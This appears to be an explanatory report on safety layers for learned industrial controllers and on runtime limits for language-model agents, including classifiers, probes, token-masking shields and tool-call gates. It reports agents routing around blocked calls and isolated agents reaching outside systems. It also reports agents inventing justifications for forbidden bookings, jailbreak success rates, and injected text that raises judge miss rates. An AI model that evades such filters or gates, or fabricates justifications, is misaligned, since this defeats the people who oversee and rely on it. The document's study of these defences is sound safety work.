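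False trips create pressure to use bypasses. Fail-safe devices stop the plant when a wire breaks or a power supply fails, even if the process is fine. If one channel causes a false trip every ten years, two channels that can each stop the vessel will cause one every five years. Many plants therefore install three channels and require two to agree, so that a single faulty channel can't stop production. If the failure rate stays the same and 10% of failures have a common cause, this raises the average probability of failing to trip when needed from 0.0010 to 0.0011.

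A false trip can cause harm. Lundteigen's example is a car airbag that inflates while the driver is steering normally. In a reactor, a sudden stop can leave material half reacted, and operators must then restart it under conditions they seldom practise. A higher integrity level is therefore not automatically safer, because it often means more complicated equipment that is harder to maintain and may stop production more often.

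### AI inside the safety function

Engineers have argued before about what kind of logic to trust in a trip. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was harder to understand, easier to change by accident, and could contain faults that went unnoticed for years. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, set out how to develop software carefully enough for use in safety systems.

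The objections to neural networks are similar but harder to answer. Lundteigen writes that the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI. Reviewers can compare a conventional trip's code with its written specification, but a trained network's specification is only implicit in its training data, and reviewers can't read its weights as they would a program. The network's behaviour may also change when conditions differ from those in the data.

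The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no set of methods is yet known to reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III.

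The report also classifies AI by how a plant uses it. Levels A and B cover AI inside a safety system or in the tools used to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

A learned optimiser that raises demands on the trip from 0.1 to one a year fits the description of level C, though a company might assume it belongs at level D because the trip has separate hardware. The report's example table allows a system to keep learning after deployment only at level D. A class III optimiser would be acceptable at level D but has no recognised method at level C.

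For systems that do use AI, the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes several protective designs. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects a problem, or a conventional program can confine the AI's output to a safe range. The second design, which the text calls a safety cage, is a shield. The text warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI ends up imitating the limiter, and it suggests barrier functions for systems that respond slowly.

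Another option is to let several networks vote, but they too can fail together from a common cause. If half of all failures affected two networks at once, perhaps because both had learned from the same plant records, adding the second would only halve the probability of failure. The text recommends using different teams, data and hardware, and providing evidence from tests and simulation that the networks don't fail together.

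Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI to become part of a safety instrumented function only in rare cases. Using it there would require steps that existing standards do not cover, such as preparing training data and monitoring inputs for changes during operation. They see more immediate uses in office work around the safety system, such as classifying equipment failures and finding contradictions in a hazard analysis.

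Standards bodies are now turning the technical report into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI used within safety functions, as well as conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI. The vessel's trip is an example of the latter. *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards institute ISS, lists the third part, which contains worked examples, as a committee draft with comments closing in April 2026.

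The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* records that voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope covers class I software, and class II when developers also follow TS 22440. For class III, it applies integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software, so a company that wanted to use a class III network to control the vessel's trip would still have no standard to certify it against.

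## How operating plants combine learned controllers with limits and trips

Plants that have published results from learned controllers run them in the ordinary control layer and keep conventional controls and protection in place around them. A butadiene tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, has run this way since 2022.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in the purification tower has to stay near a set level to maintain product quality, and the tower should use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Sudden weather changes disturb both. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to balance these aims. Earlier attempts to automate the job with conventional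 controllers had failed.

In August 2020, the plant's owner at the time, JSR, began a trial with Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train a policy with the reinforcement-learning algorithm FKDPP. They used past operating data to check whether the policy was stable and how it responded to problems. They then tried it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

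For six months, the policy could only suggest settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, acting as a kind of safety shield. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves directly. It ran for those 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-spec product.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the policy "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted its moves, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy at any time. The control system also worked with separate emergency shutdown equipment.

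In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that nervous operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and staff say they learn from its more surprising moves.

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had used under manual control. The result covers about a year, in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and doesn't apply to the whole plant's steam use. By 2026, the policy had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

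The 35-day test was too short to reveal rare problems. A policy that needed a takeover 31 times a year on average would still have a 5% chance of running for 35 days without one. Four years without a problem is much better evidence, but by the same calculation it can't rule out a problem every 16 months. By comparison, the pressure vessel's trip was designed for one demand every ten years.

It is also unclear how much of that record came from a single policy. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns.

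Neither company's account gives the number of times the rule-based limits changed one of the policy's moves or an interlock acted. The record of good product and no takeovers could therefore come from a policy that needed almost no correction or from one that the limits corrected every day.

### What FKDPP's penalty does

FKDPP stands for Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, explain that it divides a large control problem among several learning agents. The best action for one agent depends on what the others do, so if they all change quickly, each one learns to respond to behaviour that the others have already abandoned. FKDPP slows these changes with a penalty on relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence. At each update, an agent maximises

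expected reward − (1/η) · KL(new policy‖previous policy)

where 1/η has the same role as the penalty weight β. Smaller updates also reduce errors in the estimates of future reward.

The reference moves with every update, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. In theory, for a single repeated decision, many updates have the same effect as one weaker penalty, as with the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested on language models.

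In the heater example, full heat starts with a probability of 0.01% and earns 1 more unit of reward than any other action. With 1/η = 1, one update raises its probability to only 0.03%. Ten updates raise it to 69%, although no single update has a divergence above 0.12 nats. A fixed reference with β = 0.1 would also give 69%.

The formula doesn't require the starting policy to resemble the operators. Yokogawa says one advantage of FKDPP is that it needs no labelled data. The tower's policy learned by trial and error on a simulator, so it is not surprising that it found valve movements that, according to the plant's staff, "humans would never think of". The penalty made training steadier, and operators could reject moves they didn't trust during the six-month review.

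### Checks on learned cooling

Data centre operators also have to respect a temperature limit and want to reduce a large energy bill. Google first used a neural network to recommend cooling settings, which operators entered themselves. The operators found this too much work, so Google let the system control the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the safeguards.

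Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. It removed actions whose predictions were low-confidence, then checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. A control system at the data centre then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the system still violated a safety constraint, it switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually, to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also return to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

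The second check could catch a fault in the cloud program or a corrupted instruction, but not a faulty temperature sensor that both checks relied on.

Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao reported that savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Google's earlier savings figure of 40%, for the recommendation system, drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

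*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their own method reinforcement learning and say it is similar to Google's. The safeguards would work the same way with either kind of controller.

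Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, ran the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Their system had to meet 59 constraints on its actions, such as allowed ranges for water temperature, and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the first group by never proposing a forbidden action. For the second, it trained ten neural networks to predict the readings and kept an action only if

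average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation across the networks. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F and the average prediction for an action is 44.2°F. With a spread of 0.5°F, the action passes. With a spread of 1°F, the total is 45.2°F and the system rejects it.

The system then chose among the remaining actions by predicted energy use, again penalising those on which the networks disagreed. Networks tend to disagree about actions that are rare in their training data, so the penalty discouraged unfamiliar behaviour, much as HOFLON's reconstruction error does. However, in 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day at one decision every five minutes, the system favoured uncertain actions to collect new data. The constraints still applied to these experiments.

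In three-month tests, the learned controller and the buildings' existing rules took turns from day to day. The learned controller used 9% less energy in one building and 13% less in the other, and it met the constraints about as often as the existing rules did. Some constraints were so tight that even the existing rules broke them. Others conflicted, which left the learned controller with no allowed action, and it then handed control back to the existing rules.

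The controller also learned to work around sensors that disagreed. The 45°F limit applied to the sensor on the main supply pipe, and one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The controller therefore set that chiller to 47°F, and the supply sensor read 45°F. This saved energy and was harmless if the supply sensor was correct, but if that sensor read low, the controller had learned to let the water exceed 45°F.

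### Learning from a data centre's own records

Meta trained its data center cooling policy in a simulator because training on live equipment risked overheating and service failures (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues considered accurate simulators too hard to build, so they trained entirely on records from a commercial data centre in China, covering 20 months for one server room and 15 for another (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

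The training objective penalised the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Unlike FKDPP's penalty, this one kept the policy close to the existing controllers' behaviour. A second penalty discouraged actions that were inconsistent with a model of how heat moves through the room.

The 25°C limit on the air reaching the servers entered training as a price. For each sensor, the program subtracted a multiple of

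ln(1 + exp(temperature − 25))

from the reward. This term is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C, so the policy has a reason to stay well below the limit. But a large enough energy saving could still outweigh it.

As another safeguard, the data centre's operator limited how many cooling units the policy controlled. At first it could run only four of the 10 or 11 units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. The operator then allowed six, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations and reported energy savings of 14% to 21%. The largest savings came from runs of 24 and 55 hours in the autumn, which they compared with conventional control on two days in May. In a longer test with four units, they ran each controller for 14 days, and both kept the air below 25°C.

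A newer system for hotels, described in *From Data to Valves* (2026), adds a stricter run-time limit but has not yet controlled a building. Ali, Rehman and colleagues train a policy each night on a small computer in the hotel, penalising the squared distance between its actions and those of the policy already in use. As with FKDPP, this penalty limits each update but allows drift over many nights, so they separately measure the new policy's distance from the building's conventional controller before approving it.

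A fixed rule then prevents any valve from moving more than 10 percentage points in one step. The policy currently runs in shadow mode on 104 units, meaning the program records its commands but the conventional controller still operates the valves.

| System | How it restrains the policy | Limits on its commands | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS tower | Penalty on change between updates | Rule-based limits | Operators |
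| Google data centres | Removal of low-confidence actions | Checks in the cloud and on site | On-site rules |
| Trane buildings | Penalty on uncertain predictions | Predicted constraints, then the building system's checks | Existing rules |
| Data centre in China | Penalty on distance from recorded actions | Averaging of recent commands | Conventional controllers ran the other units in early tests |
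| Hotels | Penalty on distance from the policy in use | 10 points per step | Conventional controller |

### Why the layers are hard to test separately

None of these projects removed a single safeguard from a working plant to measure its effect. Luo and colleagues explain that they did not have time to run two versions for long enough to account for changes in the weather and the equipment. Removing a trip for an experiment would also put people in danger.

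Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small test system of 22 servers, where overheating mattered less, and set a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the other learning methods used less energy than theirs but broke the limit, while theirs stayed within it. Multiplying the weight on the temperature term by five and by ten made little difference to energy use and led to no violations. These tests support the design as a whole, but they don't show how often the commercial data centre would have overheated without the penalty on unfamiliar actions.

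Most of the evidence also comes from companies with an interest in the result. Yokogawa sells the system that ENEOS uses and sponsored Control Global's article. A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the project had followed Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability, but two of the people who set up the project had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. Google and Trane employees wrote the paper on their buildings, and Global Data Solutions helped fund and write the one on the Chinese data centre. Companies are also less likely to publish failed trials.

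These reports are good evidence that learned controllers can save energy when conventional protection is in place. They can't show which layer of protection prevented an accident, or whether the controllers would have been safe without that protection.

### How one layer changes the work of another

A divergence penalty can reduce how often the trip has to act. In the pressure-vessel example, an optimiser that ran closer to the limits raised demands on the trip from one every ten years to one a year. A penalty that kept the optimiser near the operators' usual pressure could prevent much of that increase, making the hazard rarer without making the trip more reliable. The penalty would have to measure how far the optimiser departs from the operators' behaviour, preferably comparing pressures as well as heater settings.

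The same penalty could increase demands on the trip after a fault. If the cooling line is partly blocked, the penalty discourages the policy from cutting the heat, so the trip may have to act when a less restricted policy would have kept the pressure under control. Whether the penalty helps overall depends on how many demands come from unusual moves by the controller and how many from equipment faults.

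A shield can hide the fact that a policy is getting worse. Suppose the vessel's policy continues to learn after deployment and makes 1,440 decisions a day. In January, 1% of its proposals are unsafe, or about 14 a day. By June, the figure is 20%, or 288 a day. The shield corrects them, so the pressure records look much the same in both months.

If the shield wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in 1,000, an unsafe action reaches the heater about every 69 days in January and every 3.5 days in June. The trip is therefore needed more often in June, although neither the shield nor the trip has changed.

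Engineers can detect this by recording the number and size of the shield's corrections. A rise could mean that the policy has changed or that the plant has, for example because deposits are building up in the cooling line. Either would justify an inspection. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's choices with those of the existing rules, and in doing so also found constraints that were stricter than necessary.

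### Proposed and executed actions

When a safeguard changes a command, engineers have both a proposed and an executed action to record. Suppose a hotel valve is 40% open and the conventional controller would move it to 45%. The learned policy proposes 90%, but Ali and colleagues' limit of 10 points per step reduces this to 50%. The proposed action is 45 points from the conventional one, and the executed action is 5 points from it. If the conventional settings and the policy's both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the divergence is 253 nats for the proposed action and about 3 nats for the executed one.

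The proposed action is a better sign of policy drift than the executed action, which shows what the valve actually did. A monitor that uses only executed actions would report a fairly modest departure here. The limit also only delays the policy, because the valve can reach 90% in five steps if the policy keeps proposing it.

Zhan and colleagues' system executes the mean of the policy's latest five proposals. If the policy switches from 40% to 90% fan speed, the fan receives 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and finally 90%. This avoids abrupt changes but also slows necessary responses to rising temperatures. With a decision every five minutes, the fan takes 20 minutes after the first step to reach 90%.

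A program that learns from its own operation needs a record of the actions that were actually carried out. If the log showed the hotel valve as 90% open when it was really 50% open, the program would learn that a wide-open valve provides little cooling. Ali and colleagues therefore train on the command that the valve received.

The researchers also found that the step limit interfered with training. Their learning algorithm normally adjusts a bonus for varied actions until the policy reaches a target level of randomness. With the limit in place, the policy could never reach the target, so the algorithm kept adjusting the bonus. They replaced the automatic adjustment with a fixed schedule.

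### When to return to conventional control

In guidance from December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and their partner agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions in plants, because the models can produce plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions.

CISA and its partners tell plants using AI of any kind to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of performance or safety, but leave the figures to each plant. Luo and colleagues' system returned to the existing rules when it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on. Ali and colleagues' design can put a policy in control after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and removes the policy if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap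 between these rates helps to prevent constant switching. A pressure vessel would need much lower rates, and it could also be returned to conventional control when the shield's corrections pass a threshold, before any violation occurs.

The agencies also advise plants to limit how much AI directly controls equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The Yokkaichi policy fully met that advice during the six months when operators entered its suggestions. Operators still supervise the policy and can stop it, but they no longer approve each move. The agencies also recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs, and revising safety procedures to cover the new ways the plant can fail.

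A threshold for switching off a learned controller is useful only if something else can safely run the process from its current state. Google's data centres could return to automatic rules that already worked. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never controlled the two valves, so operators would have to go back to adjusting them every 15 minutes. After four years of routine AI control, they would need regular practice to do that well.

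## Hard limits on what language models output and do

Developers can also restrict a language model while it runs, when the training-time penalty no longer applies. Some limits are exact. If the records agent's database account has no permission to delete records, the model cannot delete any through that account. Other limits are statistical. A filter for harmful text will miss some of it and block some harmless answers, and developers can only estimate how often each error happens.

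### Limits that hold every time

The simplest exact limit is to withhold a permission. An argument check examines the details of a tool call. For example, the deletion tool could accept only record numbers from a list of duplicates compiled by an ordinary program. It would then reject a command to empty the table, even though the faulty scoring program would have rewarded it. To cap total spending or deletions, the program must also add up what earlier calls did, because a limit of 50 deletions per call doesn't prevent the agent from making a thousand calls.

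Token masking acts earlier, while the model is still writing the call. It removes forbidden tokens just as a shield's mask removes heater settings. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a shield for agents that have to follow company manuals.

Several tool names can begin with the same tokens. If the records agent may call "delete duplicate" but not "delete table", the program can't mask "delete" and must mask "table" after it. MENTOR masks part of a tool name only if every tool name that could still result is forbidden. It masks argument values one at a time, so a forbidden combination of individually acceptable values can still get through. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before running it.

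These limits can precisely restrict tokens, accounts and amounts, but not meaning. Masking the word "payroll" doesn't stop the agent from finding the same table by its number. Permissions also control only the routes their designers knew about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had reached outside systems during an OpenAI test that July.

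### Filters for harmful text

No exact test can identify instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, so developers train classifiers to recognise them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of these filters, both trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what the model may say. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

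That design judged requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. This was harder to fool but took 50% more compute, so they put a check that uses less compute in front of it.

The final version of that check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations as it generates text. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

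If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal.

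The table compares four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
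| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly needs the least computing, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing used for Claude Opus 4.0. The evidence that it is harder to break than the first design is weaker. If it were no harder to break, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

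The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is also less clear than it looks. The version of the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Combining the probe with a classifier lowered the success rate further. New attacks could succeed more often, since people would design them with the filter in mind.

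If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter refuses will be harmless, even if it refuses only a small fraction of harmless requests. Suppose 10 in every million requests are harmful. A filter that refuses nearly all of those and 0.05% of the rest will refuse about 500 harmless requests per million and at most 10 harmful ones.

Developers can choose to accept many more false alarms. When Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards passed requests to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions because it thought misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic. An update in August reduced the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%.

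Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fewer interventions could mean that a filter has become more accurate or that it misses more. Anthropic says it checked that its retrained biology classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research requests.

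A safety check that runs alongside a language model may finish too late to stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model this way to avoid delaying the answer. OpenAI also monitors all tool-using work that its Astra model does for outside customers, and this monitoring takes significant computing power.

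### Rules that a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a program, called a gate, can enforce if it has to decide on each tool call before the call takes effect. The example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments for a user. Ray requires the gate to stop every sequence of actions that breaks the rule and never interfere with one that follows it.

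Suppose the assistant may send each recipient at most $500 a day. The gate keeps a daily total for each recipient. If one of them has already received $420 today, the gate blocks any payment over $80. The gate needs a clock that the assistant can't change, but it doesn't have to interpret anything. The guarantee covers only the rule as written, so the assistant could still send $500 to each of a hundred recipients unless the designer also capped the overall total.

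A gate can also enforce "send nothing after the user withdraws access". Any violation of either rule happens at one identifiable action, which the gate can block. Ray proves that a gate can enforce only rules of this kind, and only if it can determine from the record so far whether the next action would break them.

A gate that can only allow or block actions can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." If the gate allows a payment, the assistant might never confirm it, and the gate can't get the money back. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that the assistant would have confirmed. A more intelligent gate would have the same problem. A program could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both, but only if the payment system allows the delay.

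Designers can often substitute a rule that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment before the user confirms it" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second rule allows at most one unconfirmed payment at a time.

Checking a set of rules in advance can be harder than enforcing it. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether the rules would ever block anything. This problem doesn't arise when totals only rise and each is compared with a fixed number, as with the daily cap. A designer who lets refunds reduce the totals may no longer be able to check the rules before using them.

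### A rule that needs a judge

The assistant must also never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check recipients against the list exactly, but it needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an email contains personal data. The judge gives each email a score, and the gate blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more personal data but also blocks more harmless emails.

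Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to this trade-off. For any chosen miss rate, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked emails. A designer who wants fewer errors of both kinds therefore has to give the judge more information or use a judge that extracts more from the same information.

Misses add up over a long task. If a judge independently misses 1% of violations and the assistant attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 18%. Ray's simplest method keeps the risk over 20 steps below 5% by limiting the miss rate at each step to 0.25%.

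Certifying a low miss rate takes many examples. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were malicious. When Ray set the thresholds to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. At 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

The 5% result is weak evidence about the judges, because even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. The usual method needs at least 19 malicious examples to certify a 5% miss rate, and each test set its threshold with only about half of the 35 malicious instructions. By the same calculation, certifying a 0.25% miss rate would take 399 examples.

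These guarantees also depend on future violations resembling the examples. When Ray added a short misleading passage to the text the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

### What the agent does after a block

When a gate blocks a call, the agent learns that the call failed and may repeat it, give up or look for another way to do the same thing. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and receive the same scores from the judge. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Nobody could detect this difference using records made without a gate, so designers have to test the agent and the gate together.

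Ray did this with a small agent in 949 episodes that included attempts to misdirect it.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks largely because it blocked most calls. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would have reduced the 45 successes to about 10. The larger judge had no statistically significant effect on attacks. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate, and 22 succeeded only with it.

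In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case from a study of agents that handle transactions. A safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, finished fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study.

### A gate for an overloaded power grid

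Blocking can also lead an agent to a better action. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model, Qwen3-14B, operate a simulated power grid in which some lines were already overloaded. The model had eight steps to remove the overloads and could make up to three proposals at each step. A gate tried each proposal on a copy of the simulator, then either applied it to the grid or blocked it and prompted the model for another.

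The grids in this test needed several actions to recover, so the gate had to accept some actions that left lines overloaded. If it accepted only actions that fully restored the grid, it would block the first step of every solution. But a gate that accepts any action that reduces the total overload can let one line get much worse. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one line's overload nearly doubles.

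Zhou and colleagues prove that any single score has this kind of flaw. One grid state can be better than another on one power line and worse on a second, but a single score has to rank one state higher or rate them equal. Their gate checks every line and rejects any action that causes a new overload or makes an existing one more than about 5% worse.

The table shows how many episodes ended with no overloads. Zhou and colleagues ran three selected scenarios seven times each, then all 24 scenarios five times each.

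| What the gate admits | Three scenarios | All 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1 of 21 | Not tested |
| Only full recovery | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload at most 5% higher | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded line, and no line much worse | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The second row from the top and the last row use the same language model, so the difference between their results comes from the gate. The three selected scenarios make the single-score gate look worse than it is, since it succeeded 80% of the time on the full set. Banning new overloads accounts for most of the improvement. The limit on each line matters more when someone is trying to damage the grid. In 120 cases designed to concentrate the overload on one line, the single-score gate admitted 43, the ban on new overloads admitted 11 and the full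 gate admitted none.

The gate's guarantee assumes that the real grid will respond exactly as the simulator predicts. This was true in the experiments because the "real" grid was another copy of the simulator. On an actual grid, an incorrect line rating or an unreported open switch could let the gate admit an action that overloads a line, just as a blocked cooling line can make the vessel's shield wrong. The 5% allowance also compounds, so an overload could grow by 48% over eight steps.

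The gate can't guarantee recovery either, because the language model still has to propose useful actions. In a second simulation, of energy use in buildings, the model Gemma-3-12B recovered in only 10 of 15 episodes. In one scenario, the gate admitted every action the model proposed, but the model never proposed the last one it needed. The simulator decides which actions are safe, which is closer to the 2025 guidance for plants than leaving that decision to a language model.

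### Advice after a refusal

MENTOR, the shield that masks tokens, also suggests what the agent should do next. One example is a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. A language model translates the manual into logical rules once, in advance. As with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, a program then treats the task as a game and works out which calls would make it impossible to follow the rules. It also works out which would bring the task closer to completion.

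If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distance and suggests the missing check. It also prevents the agent from ending the task before making the required booking, until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls. MENTOR can't force the agent to make the booking.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. The table shows results for two commercial models that received advice as text.

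| Type of task | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Success improved in all eight comparisons, unlike in Ray's tests, where gates lowered it. The smallest gain, for Haiku on retail tasks, could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 points. The same four researchers created this benchmark. Llama 3.1, a small open model, sometimes failed to act on the advice. Masking and boosting tokens raised its success from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Stronger models generally did better with text alone.

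MENTOR's checks are exact, but they depend on language models for two of their inputs, one of which is the translation of the manual. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept their meaning. MENTOR uses a different formal language, but a mistranslated rule would be wrong every time it applied.

The other input comes from a model that reads the user's request and the results of tool calls. Without MENTOR, agents sometimes invented an urgent reason to book business class. MENTOR takes the reason from the original request, so the agent can't change it. However, the model could still misread the request. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so an agent could also tell a customer something false without breaking any of MENTOR's rules.

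### A safe state for a language model

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the vessel's safe state is refusing the request or, as Fable 5 does, passing it to a less capable model. For an agent, it is usually doing nothing. Ray treats a blocked call as having no outside effect, so such a call can't break any rule that a gate can enforce.

Stopping partway through a task can still cause harm. If the records agent is moving customer records between two databases and stops after deleting them from the first, some records may be in neither. The safe state is the last complete copy, which designers can restore by making the databases undo any unfinished move. An email has no safe state once someone has read it. The vessel has a margin between the trip at 10 bar and the pressure that would burst it, but an email has no such margin, so the gate has to stop a harmful email before it is sent.

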